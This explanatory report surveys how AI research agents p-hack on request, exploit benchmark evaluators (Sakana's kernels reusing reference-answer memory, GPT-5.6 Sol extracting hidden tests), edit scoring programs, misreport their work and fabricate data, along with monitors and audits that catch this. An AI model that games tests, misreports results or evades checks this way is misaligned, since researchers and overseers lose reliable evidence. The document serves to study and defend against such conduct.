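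Both agents reportedly refused when asked plainly for significant results, but complied when the prompt presented the search for them as a legitimate way to report uncertainty. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites the work as evidence that models can tailor their conclusions to what a researcher seems to want.

The reworded request is hard to refuse because honest researchers make it too. Running many defensible analyses is good practice when researchers publish the full range of estimates. It becomes p-hacking when someone reports only the most favourable estimate, which may happen after the agent has finished its work.

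Ten runs are too few to show that an agent will always refuse. An agent that complies in one session out of ten on average would still refuse in all ten runs 35% of the time. A published null result doesn't prove that the true effect is zero, so a significant estimate from one of these sessions is suspicious but not necessarily false.

A study's design limits what a search for significant results can find. In a randomized experiment, an analyst can compare two group averages with few other decisions. In an observational study, the analyst also has to choose whom to include, which background variables to adjust for and how to model them, and each choice is another chance to get a significant result.

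### Data with no effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated datasets in which every effect was zero, so the true answer was known. They asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time on such data, but the agents reported significant results in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

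A researcher who reported the best of 15 independent tests would also reach 54%, and one who reported the best of 41 would reach 88%. The agents may have run fewer tests than that, because looking at the data before deciding what to test has a similar effect.

The agents behaved inconsistently on real data. When asked for the most statistically compelling result from the data of a famous minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis if that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same specification every time. In an immigration dataset, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

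An agent's claim that it showed restraint is therefore poor evidence that it did. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem, because the set of tests they counted depended on the data too.

### Verdicts on one immigration hypothesis

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separated an agent's choice of analysis from the conclusion it draws. They asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 human teams had tested the same hypothesis on the same data.

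Each agent ran 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a confirmatory prompt with instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that declared support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimates significant in the predicted direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |

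Claude Code's verdicts reversed, but its estimates barely changed. The small rise in its share of significant estimates could be due to chance, as could both changes for Codex.

The stable estimates don't rule out p-hacking, because someone can pick favourable estimates without shifting the whole distribution. The percentages cover every model the agent ran, including those its conclusion ignored. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, and nearly a fifth were significant in the predicted direction, so a typical run already had about ten favourable estimates to choose from.

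Alizadeh and colleagues traced the change to decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code often set a rule in advance, such as declaring support only if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Ten of its 20 conclusions quoted such a rule, compared with two under the confirmatory prompt. Twelve of the confirmatory plans had no explicit criterion, and at least ten of those runs declared support. Nine neutral plans also lacked a criterion, but only two of those runs declared support. The confirmatory prompt gave the agent a reason to reach a favourable verdict, and the lack of a rule allowed it to do so.

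Claude Code openly loosened a standard in only three confirmatory runs. In one of them, it acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which summary of the results it used, then picked the more lenient one. These counts are approximate because the paper gives slightly different totals for the neutral plans in two places.

Giving the agents a prior belief had much less effect than telling them what to find. In a third set of runs, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduced support for social policy. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in five of 20 runs and Codex in four, and neither agent's average estimate changed much.

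An artifact reviewer who reran Claude Code's regressions would get the same coefficients whatever the conclusion claimed. But a distorted conclusion is easier to catch than a hidden search if the authors submit all the estimates. The reviewer can then compare the conclusion with those estimates and with any rule the agent wrote before it began.

### Assigned personas

The immigration study covers one hypothesis and two agents. Bertran and colleagues used three datasets and four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. In each task, the researchers fixed the quantity to estimate but let the agent choose the method.

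Each agent received one of five personas. One was neutral, one considered the hypothesis implausible and one considered it plausible. The other two sought support for it, one within conventional practice and the other with explicit encouragement to p-hack. The share of runs in which the agent declared support differed between the sceptical persona and the one encouraged to p-hack by 34 percentage points in the television task and 66 in the programming task. The share differed only modestly between the personas that considered the hypothesis plausible and implausible. The stated belief made a similarly modest difference in the immigration study.

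An AI auditor then read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs by the three personas that weren't looking for support, 53% by the persona that sought support conventionally, and 57% by the one told to p-hack. Removing the rejected runs narrowed but did not close the gap in conclusions.

The experiment is good evidence that the instructions caused the shift, because the researchers changed the persona while keeping the model and data the same. The evidence that the shift persisted among methodologically sound runs is weaker, because "sound" means only that the auditor approved them. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and it may have missed bad work. Some of the shift would probably remain even with a perfect auditor, because the auditor judges one run at a time, and a steered agent can choose a defensible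 analysis that it would not have chosen without the instruction.

The models date from 2025. The results from Gunsilius and colleagues suggest that newer models still behave this way, although the two experiments measured different things.

### Cunningham's 651 papers

Experiments with assigned prompts can't show what agents usually do when they write papers for other purposes. Papers that the economist Scott Cunningham describes in a post excerpted in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) might show this. He took all 651 papers that AI agents had written without human guidance for the APE project at the Social Catalyst Lab, which estimate the effects of policies and programmes from real data. He used Claude Code to extract the papers and sent them to OpenAI for analysis along many dimensions. He mainly wanted to learn what AI agents believe about the rhetoric people use to communicate,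 but in the post's title he also asks whether the agents p-hack.

A collection this large can reveal patterns that no single paper can. If far more p-values fall just below 0.05 than just above it, the results were probably selected. No person guided the individual papers, so the selection would have to come from the agents or the system that ran them.

A cluster of p-values just below 0.05 would not identify which papers had manipulated results, because many results just below the threshold are honest. The absence of a cluster would not show that the agents' results were honest either, because an agent that chose between entirely different research designs could end up with p-values well below 0.05. Finished papers omit the analyses the agent tried and dropped, so an examiner would need the execution logs to count them.

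### A logged search with held-back data

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, proposes a way to keep those records. The researcher writes the instructions and a program that scores each attempt on a fixed dataset. The agent can search freely but may edit only one script. It changes the script, runs the scoring program and keeps the change if the score improves. Every attempt goes into a log, including failures and crashes. After the search ends, the researcher scores the winning script once on data that was never in the agent's workspace.

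Shin tried this on forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The task was to combine 23 forecasters' predictions into a forecast more accurate than their simple average. Claude Code ran three separate searches on data up to 2016, and Shin then tested the best method from each search on data from 2017–2025. The table gives each method's typical error as a multiple of the simple average's, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

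| Search | Experiments | Relative error, search data | Relative error, held-back data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three methods looked successful during the search. On the held-back data, the second method's advantage shrank from 49% to 19%, and the third method did worse than the simple average. A reviewer who reran the third script on the original data would have reproduced its 19% improvement without seeing that it disappeared on new data.

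With only 36 quarters of held-back data, neither of the two surviving improvements is statistically significant. Shin treats the significance tests as descriptive and calls the held-back results "a guardrail rather than proof". One reason for this caution is that a language model may have learned about the later period in training, even if the data are not in its workspace.

Shin told the agent to tune one method and not to combine it with others, but also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. All three searches eventually moved beyond simple tuning, and in one the agent built a largely different method based on ranking the forecasters. The log recorded when and how this happened, which the final scores would not have shown. The file restrictions could stop the agent from rewriting the scoring program, but only a person reading the log could decide whether it had ignored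 the written instructions.

### Whole sessions left out

Readers can't tell from a complete log of one search how many other searches were run. Shin reported all three searches. Another researcher could run the same three and publish only the second, with all 228 of its experiments in the log. Readers would learn that the method beat the average by 19% on new data, but not that one of the three searches had failed.

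Whether the omission biases the result depends on when the researcher chose the search. If they picked the second search because it scored best on the original data, and then scored only that one on the held-back data, the held-back result is still a fair test. If they scored all three on the held-back data and kept the best, the test is no longer fair, because the same data was used to choose the search. The published log and numbers would be identical in both cases.

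Running more sessions raises the chance of a false success, just as running more significance tests does. If each session produces a worthless method with a 5% chance of passing the final test, 20 independent sessions have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. A researcher can then submit the log of the successful session unaltered and delete the others.

A researcher can also get different results to choose from without pressuring the agent. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses about trading in SPY, a large American stock-market fund. The agents differed substantially in which measures they used, so their results varied. A researcher could send 150 neutral prompts, report only the session they preferred, and truthfully state that the agent had not been told to find any particular result.

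Testing a method on data that do not exist yet offers better protection. Shin added the later figures only after the searches had ended, but most of them were already public, so readers have to trust that nobody tried them earlier. If a researcher publishes the winning method now and tests it on next year's growth figures, they cannot tune it to those figures by rerunning the analysis today, though they would still have to commit to one method.

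*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies similar reasoning to studies that use a language model to measure things, such as whether people ate less, judging from their food diaries. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection in these studies because a researcher can rerun an existing model with different prompts until one gives a significant result. As its title indicates, the paper proposes preregistering the analysis for a model that has not yet been released.

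### Rerunning the agent

Reviewers of agent-written research have an option that they never had with human authors, which is to repeat the decisions as well as the calculations. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value. They reset the agent, give it many random subsamples of the data, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. They also run that analysis on each subsample to find out where its p-value looks at least as favourable as the one reported. The correction depends on the ratio

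λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when it looks favourable) ÷ (how often it chooses the analysis overall).

By conditional probability, the corrected p-value is roughly λ times the reported one. If the results don't affect the agent's choice of analysis, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. But suppose an agent chooses an analysis in 48% of favourable subsamples and only 20% of all subsamples. Then λ is the ratio of these rates, 2.4, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.072. In the researchers' simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

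The method requires many extra runs, and the agent's behavior has to be stable enough to measure. It also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data and did not revise it afterwards, so it corrects for selection by the agent but not by a researcher who rewrote the prompt six times or threw away 19 sessions.

Reviewers could account for sessions an author discarded by running new ones. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that agents reproduce much of the variation among human analysts while making their choices explicit. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, the paper also proposes comparing a finding with the alternatives that agents produce when the prompt changes slightly. If the published estimate is more extreme than nearly all of these, readers should give it little weight, whether the author discarded other sessions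 or was lucky with the first. Running new sessions would cost far more than rerunning a script, but it doesn't require the author to have kept every log.

### The agent's disposition and the user's intent

In all the experiments with assigned prompts, the researchers wrote the instructions, so they could measure how the agent tends to respond to a given request. A journal editor with a finished paper doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do, and can't infer the user's intent from the result.

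Bertran and colleagues want authors to disclose their exact prompts along with their code and data. This would expose instructions as blunt as the ones Wansink emailed to Siğirci. But authors supply the prompts themselves, as they do the data, and could leave out an earlier version. A prompt that asks for uncertainty to be reported also may not show whether the author plans to publish every estimate or only one, and the paper itself is better evidence of which they did.

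*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to resist pressure toward a different answer. Reviewers can test an agent's integrity by running the same analysis with and without a hint about the desired answer. They can't repeat the work of the person who wrote the prompt in this way, so they need records of that person's dated plan, the number of sessions and the reason for choosing one of them.

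An agent that refuses to p-hack makes p-hacking less convenient, but it can't prevent a user from running several honest sessions and choosing the result they prefer. A compliant agent can also mislead a user who meant no harm. In the zero-effect experiment, an economist who asked any of the four agents for one compelling finding and published the first session's result would have had more than a 50% chance of reporting an effect that did not exist.

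## Sakana's GPU code that exploited its benchmark

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist v2, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes programs for graphics chips. It claimed these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Within days, outsiders showed that some of the programs had passed Sakana's correctness test without doing the calculation.

This is evaluator exploitation, which means raising a score through a flaw in the scoring program or access to its answers, without doing the task better. Nobody had asked the system for false results. It kept the programs that scored best, and Sakana's developers did not know the scores were wrong.

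### How the system wrote and chose kernels

A GPU is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs on it and performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, but most AI researchers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a programming library. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run.

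*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sakana's system handled the 250 PyTorch tasks in KernelBench. Language models first translated each task into a CUDA kernel. A test program then compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's. If the two differed by more than a small tolerance, the model received a summary of the error and tried again.

Once a kernel passed, the system tried to speed it up. In each of ten rounds, it gave several language models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and the models proposed four new ones. The fastest kernel that passed became the result. The system also used successful kernels as examples for other tasks, so a kernel that had wrongly passed could influence later ones.

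The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, where its median speed-up was 1.52 times. Lange and colleagues also highlighted a few operations that ran at least 50 times faster.

### Passing the test without doing the work

The paper, which Sakana revised after the discovery, describes the flaw only as a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found what looks like a similar problem in its own experiment a few days before Sakana's announcement. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) attributes one impossibly fast result to a kernel that was given the same memory the reference answer had occupied. In simplified form, this can happen as follows:

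1. The test program runs the PyTorch code, which writes the right answer to a block of memory.
2. It releases the block without erasing it.
3. The kernel requests memory for its own output and gets the same block.
4. The kernel writes nothing and finishes almost immediately.
5. The test program finds the right answer in the block and records a correct, very fast kernel.

Other large speed-ups came from badly designed tasks. One task included a 3D convolution (a common operation in image processing) followed by a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the softmax always returned 1, whatever the convolution produced. Sakana later published a kernel for this task that used the constant 1 and ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. The kernel's code still contained the convolution, but the compiler could discard it because its result was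 never used.

That kernel gives the right answer for any input, so testing it on new data would not expose the problem. Someone has to read the code or the task to see that the speed-up does not measure how well the system optimizes convolutions.

In a third highlighted task, the kernel did the whole job properly, but the comparison made it look much more impressive than it was. The task was to multiply by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so each entry of the result takes only one multiplication. The kernel used this shortcut, and the PyTorch code it was compared with did not.

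Three of the largest speed-ups in the February paper were on tasks that Sakana later classed as compromised:

| Task | Reported speed-up | Problem with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 57 times | Inefficient PyTorch code |
| 3D convolution, normalization and average | 85 times | Nearly the same answer for any input |
| Transposed 3D convolution, average, softmax and further steps | 84 times | The same answer for any input, and inefficient PyTorch code |

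For the second task, the system had already produced a kernel 112 times faster than PyTorch during translation, when the prompts did not ask for speed. An exploit of the evaluator can therefore begin as an ordinary bug or simplification that the system keeps because it scores well.

The revised paper states that the memory exploit affected "a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage can matter when the system keeps only the fastest kernel. Suppose 1% of kernels pass because of a flaw in the test. If the system tries 40 kernels for a task, the chance that at least one of them does so is

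1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%.

That kernel will usually win, because skipping the work is faster than doing it. A flaw affecting 1% of kernels could therefore decide the result of a third of the tasks. The true share would probably be lower, because kernels for the same task resemble each other.

### The discovery and Sakana's revision

Sakana had published its kernels, so anyone could run them. One user of the social network X measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, looked at the code and posted that it was "wrong in [a] subtle way". Sakana credited another user, @main_horse, with testing the kernels and identifying the cheating.

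Sakana admitted the problem almost immediately. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes a statement in which the company apologized to readers, said it had strengthened the test program, and promised to revise the paper. According to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said the system had "cheated" and that the real improvement was closer to 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results.

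The first revision was incomplete. It disclosed the memory exploit, but its abstract still claimed 50-fold speed-ups for diagonal matrices and 3D convolutions. The revision also claimed that the researchers had checked their top kernels for accuracy and for "exploitative/trivial CUDA code".

Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and listed 88 as compromised. Some had slow PyTorch code, while others had answers that were tiny, nearly uniform or almost unaffected by the input. Excluding these tasks cut the average speed-up from 3.13 times to 1.49. These figures come from a newer version of the system, so they do not directly correct the February results, but 1.49 falls within the range Ha had given.

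The paper also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions and measures its speed in more than one way. On this benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. Some lost their speed advantage when the researchers changed the input size, so even a correct kernel can be too closely fitted to its test. Sakana AI now presents this paper at the web address of the original announcement.

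### What a rerun would have shown

An artifact reviewer who reran Sakana's kernels with Sakana's test program would have obtained nearly the same speeds as the paper reported. The test program also marked the kernels as correct, so the paper could have earned a Results Reproduced badge.

A reviewer could have found the fault by reading the fastest kernels or timing them with a different test program. Sakana's archive contained 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 had passed its test. That is too many to read, but kernels that skip work tend to be the fastest, so a reviewer could start with those. METR found its suspicious kernel by manually inspecting solutions and removed it before publishing.

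*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later applied the same idea to Sakana's archive. For each of 59 tasks, its researchers reviewed the supposedly correct kernels from fastest to slowest, rejecting any that gamed the task or simply called PyTorch, until they found one they could accept. They did not run any of Sakana's kernels in this review.

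The test program could have exposed the memory exploit by running the kernel before the reference code or by erasing the memory between the two runs. Reviewers can also compare a kernel's speed with the limits of the chip. If a chip can read 3,000 gigabytes per second, a kernel that has to read one gigabyte needs at least a third of a millisecond, so a kernel that finishes sooner must have skipped something.

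Sakana's developers behaved much as authors are expected to in artifact review. They published the files that exposed them, thanked their critics and eventually replaced the paper. They would probably have helped a reviewer run the code and sincerely vouched for the results. But their honesty did not make the scores reliable, because they relied on the same flawed test as the system they built.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

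Newer models still exploit evaluators. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

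METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

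The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Even the lowest figure could be too high if METR missed some cheating.

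METR thought a huge jump in ability was unlikely, given other benchmark scores and the general trend. It also cautioned that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reported that this did not change its conclusions.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly obvious. It would worry more about a later model that cheated much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In August, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

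### Locking the evaluator

Developers can prevent some of this by keeping the scoring program and its answers out of the agent's reach. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested how well such protections work. Agents were given three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The agent's folder contained the training code, the data and the scoring program.

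An agent could cheat by editing the scoring program or by using the test data in training. To detect this, Atinafu and Cohen recorded changes to the scoring program and which files the agent's code opened during training. They also compared the reported score with one from a reference program.

They tested four levels of protection, first against a script designed to cheat in both ways and then with ordinary agents. These agents' instructions told them to improve the score and did not suggest cheating.

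| Protection | Script changed the score | Script used test data | Ordinary agents cheated successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring from a clean outside copy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No access to test data in training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped only the kind of cheating it was designed for. The ordinary agents never tried to use the test data, so a clean scoring program was enough to stop their cheating. The detectors raised no false alarms in runs where a control agent changed nothing.

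Protecting the scoring program prevents the agent from rewriting its score and slows runs only modestly. It increased the median running time by 25% to 31% with ordinary agents, while full protection added about 2% when the control agent made no changes.

The 50% rate is a poor guide to how often current agents cheat in research. The experiment used TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, two small models far behind GPT-5.6 Sol. It also counted as attempted tampering any edit that changed how the score was calculated or reported, whatever the reason. Atinafu and Cohen do not report a separate rate for each of the two designs of ordinary agent, so one design may have edited the scoring program every time and the other never.

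The absence of attempts to use test data is no more reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol searched for hidden tests. The file records can also miss data that an agent reads through a separate program.

### Tests the system has not optimized against

Locking the scoring program would not have solved Sakana's problem because, as Sakana described it, the system exploited a flaw that was already in the test program. A clean copy would have had the same flaw. As with Shin's forecasts, the winning code also needs a test that the search did not use.

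*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures exploitation in thousands of attempts by three leading models to optimize GPU kernels and other algorithms. It evaluates the code on a separate set of realistic tasks that the agents could not see. If a kernel's score rises on the visible test but not on the hidden one, the agent has probably exploited the visible test.

An AI system can exploit a test even if its developers didn't write the test. Other researchers created KernelBench, and Sakana's system still found ways to complete some of the benchmark's tasks without doing the intended work.

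## Execution logs of 300 research-agent runs

Sakana's kernels showed that an agent can exploit a flawed test, but we can't infer from one system how often agents misreport research. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Renmin University and the AI company Z.ai tried to measure this in *RIDAR* (October 2026) by auditing the execution logs of 300 runs.

Six research agents each attempted 50 tasks. Each agent paired a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model run code and edit files. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and the models ranged from Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 to the older and smaller GPT-5-mini. The median run had 185 tool calls, and the longest had 2,816.

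In 30 tasks, the agent had to carry out a complete project on a question from a recent machine-learning paper, including the idea, a literature review, experiments and a report. The other 20 were metric-guided, meaning the agent tried to raise a score computed by a program the researchers supplied. Ten of these came from MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and ten from EinsteinArena, a set of mathematical problems such as packing circles into a rectangle.

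### An auditor made of two models

The auditor looked for 14 types of integrity violation, from presenting an old idea as new to altering the scoring program. It used models from two different companies, because models tend to favour their own output. GLM-5.3 read each log in segments, answered 22 questions about the agent's experiments, plans, claims and sources, and flagged possible violations, citing line numbers as evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol checked each possible violation against the log, assigned it a type, and then read the whole log for violations GLM-5.3 had missed. A finding counted only if both models accepted it.

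To test the auditor, 17 AI researchers labelled 60 other logs by hand. Of the auditor's findings, 87% matched a violation the researchers had marked (precision), and it found 83% of the violations they had marked (recall). Both figures fell to just over 70% when a match also required the same type of violation.

These scores are good, but they may not apply to all 300 runs. The labelled logs came from agents running only two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The experts could also refine the definitions while labelling, and the auditor used the same definitions as the labels it had to match. Another group of experts might have chosen different ones.

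The number of findings also depends on how thoroughly the auditor searches. Without the extra search by GPT-5.6 Sol, recall on the labelled logs was only 39%, with 93% precision. Judging by the scores, replacing Sol with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna would have reduced the number of findings on the same logs by about 40%.

### Misreported work and inflated claims

The auditor reported 3,964 findings, with at least one in 299 of the 300 runs. If its precision and recall were the same as on the labelled logs, about 510 of these findings would be wrong, and it would have missed about 690 real violations. The total would still be close to the real number of violations because these errors mostly offset each other.

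| Tasks | Runs | Average findings per run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete research projects | 180 | 17.6 |
| MLE-Bench | 60 | 7.2 |
| EinsteinArena | 60 | 6.0 |
| All | 300 | 13.2 |

Two types made up 57.6% of the findings. In 1,541 cases, the agent misreported work it had done, and its account contradicted the log. In another 741, it inflated its contribution by overstating what the results showed or hiding an important limitation.

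One agent built an image classifier by combining several models. To check its choice of models, it repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of the data. It selected one model 38 times, but two others only 25 and 22 times. The agent later added a fourth model without repeating the check. Its report claimed that the core models had been selected in more than 90% of the resamples. An artifact reviewer who reran the final classifier would have had no reason to notice the false claim, because it was about an earlier check.

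Another agent developed a faster way for language models to generate text. It deleted a comparison figure that it recognized it had never measured, but still claimed in its conclusion that the method was the most cache-efficient of its kind. Many human authors overstate results similarly. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents do this more often.

The average of 13.2 findings per run includes minor errors as well as serious misconduct. Inventing an experiment is one of the 14 types of violation, but citing a real paper with the wrong year also counts, because the researchers class it as citation fabrication. They instructed the auditor not to excuse a violation because it was minor or because the attempt had failed. A conclusion that claimed too much still counted as a violation even if the report admitted the problem.

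A finding doesn't establish intent either. The agent that misreported its resamples may have confused one model's result with the result for the whole group.

### Readable answers and unenforced limits

Some agents used test data to shape their method, or raised their score by exploiting how the scoring program calculated it. The auditor found one or both problems in 48.3% of all metric-guided runs and in 88% of the metric-guided runs from MLE-Bench. These percentages imply about 53 of the 60 MLE-Bench runs and about five of the 60 EinsteinArena runs.

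The researchers deliberately made these violations possible. They kept the MLE-Bench answers in a folder marked private and told the agents not to use them for developing methods, but left the folder readable. They also set a 24-hour limit but let runs continue for up to 48 hours, and gave agents access to an extra GPU that the rules barred them from using. This was a sensible way to observe whether agents follow instructions, but it makes the violation rates a poor guide to benchmarks where the agent cannot open the answers.

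The definition behind the 88% includes repeatedly adapting a method to its test results, as Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 did. An agent could do this without opening the private folder, so the 88% is also not the share of runs in which an agent copied answers.

### Correction during the run

The researchers also tested whether a monitor could get agents to correct violations before they finished. They reran 20 of the tasks with three of the six agents while the monitor, GLM-5.3, read each log as it grew. When the monitor found a violation, the software sent the agent a message. When the agent tried to stop, the software kept the session open so that the monitor could review the finished work.

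The average number of findings left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4 per run, a drop of 37%. Faulty citations, misused sources and misreported work accounted for 198 of the overall reduction of 328 findings. An agent can often fix those problems by editing the text. If it has already used a test set to choose its method, it can disclose this in the report, but editing can't make the test set unused again.

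In eight of the 60 pairs, the monitored run ended with more findings than the original. The researchers examined the 67 findings left in those eight runs and concluded that the monitor had missed 57. The monitor had only a partial log and no second model to check its work. Agents rarely ignored the feedback they received.

The real improvement may be smaller than 37%, because GLM-5.3 both advised the agents as the monitor and helped judge them in the final audit, using the same questions each time. An auditor with different questions would be a better test.

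### Tasks that agents could not complete honestly

Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, gave seven models 33 tasks that were supposed to be impossible to finish without violating a rule of research. The agent could instead stop and explain why it couldn't finish honestly. Each model attempted every task once, and the researchers judged that 15.6% of the 231 runs involved misconduct and that 34.2% had some integrity problem.

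The results of the missing-data tasks are the closest to ordinary fabrication. One file of sensor readings contained nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average vibration and temperature, named four machines that were not in the file, and wrote a maintenance schedule for them.

The standard instructions strongly encouraged this. They forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before it had written its report, even though reporting failure was the correct response. Yang and colleagues ran each of the three missing-data tasks three times per model with these instructions and three times without them:

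| Missing-data tasks | Told not to stop | Instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Undisclosed fabrication | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

The table doesn't make clear whether the first row includes the undisclosed cases. If it does, removing the instruction hardly changed how often agents invented data, as the paper claims. If the rows are separate, agents invented data in 78% of runs with the instruction and 59% without it, so the instruction affected fabrication as well as disclosure. The paper's main results favour the second reading. They record a problem in 17 of 21 missing-data runs, which matches the sum of the two rows for the first round of the repeated test (12 and 5).

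On either reading, agents disclosed the substitution in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases with the instruction and about 95% of cases without it. Neither reading supports the paper's claim that every model invented data in all three tasks.

Disclosing a limitation is better than hiding it, but it does not make the results usable. Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a limitation in a separate section and left the main findings and recommendations unchanged. A reader of the abstract could easily miss that nobody had collected the data.

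The models performed much better on other faults. None of the 21 runs designed to tempt agents into tuning on test data had a problem, in sharp contrast to the MLE-Bench runs. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But a good result on a short integrity test is weak evidence about a long run in which the agent is trying to raise a score.

The rates for individual faults are imprecise because each category had only three tasks. The researchers also labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how often two people would agree on the labels.

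### Finding the evidence in a log

Luo and colleagues' 2025 auditor did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone. *DiscoveryAgent* tested whether how the log is organized also matters. Its system saves each query with its result and the current code, so an auditor can trace a claim to its source.

The developers took 50 claims from the final report of each of three systems that had worked on the same task, classifying variable stars. The systems were DiscoveryAgent, another AI scientist called Kosmos, and a general coding agent. The developers altered 25 claims in each set to make the results look better, then asked an AI auditor to find the false ones in the logs. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

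As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's runs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. It scored lower on the other two systems. When it had only the reports, its scores on all three systems fell to between 0.14 and 0.32. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor could find very little without the logs.

The coding agent's report originally warned that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The developers deleted that warning, and all three audits of the altered report missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the log, but it was scattered across several experiments, so a reader would have had to recognize that two separate steps used the same data. Post-hoc selection can be hard to detect for the same reason, since each step can look reasonable on its own.

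The developers also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had the audit agent and the logs found 3.5 errors on average, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and code. The difference is large, but the groups were very small.

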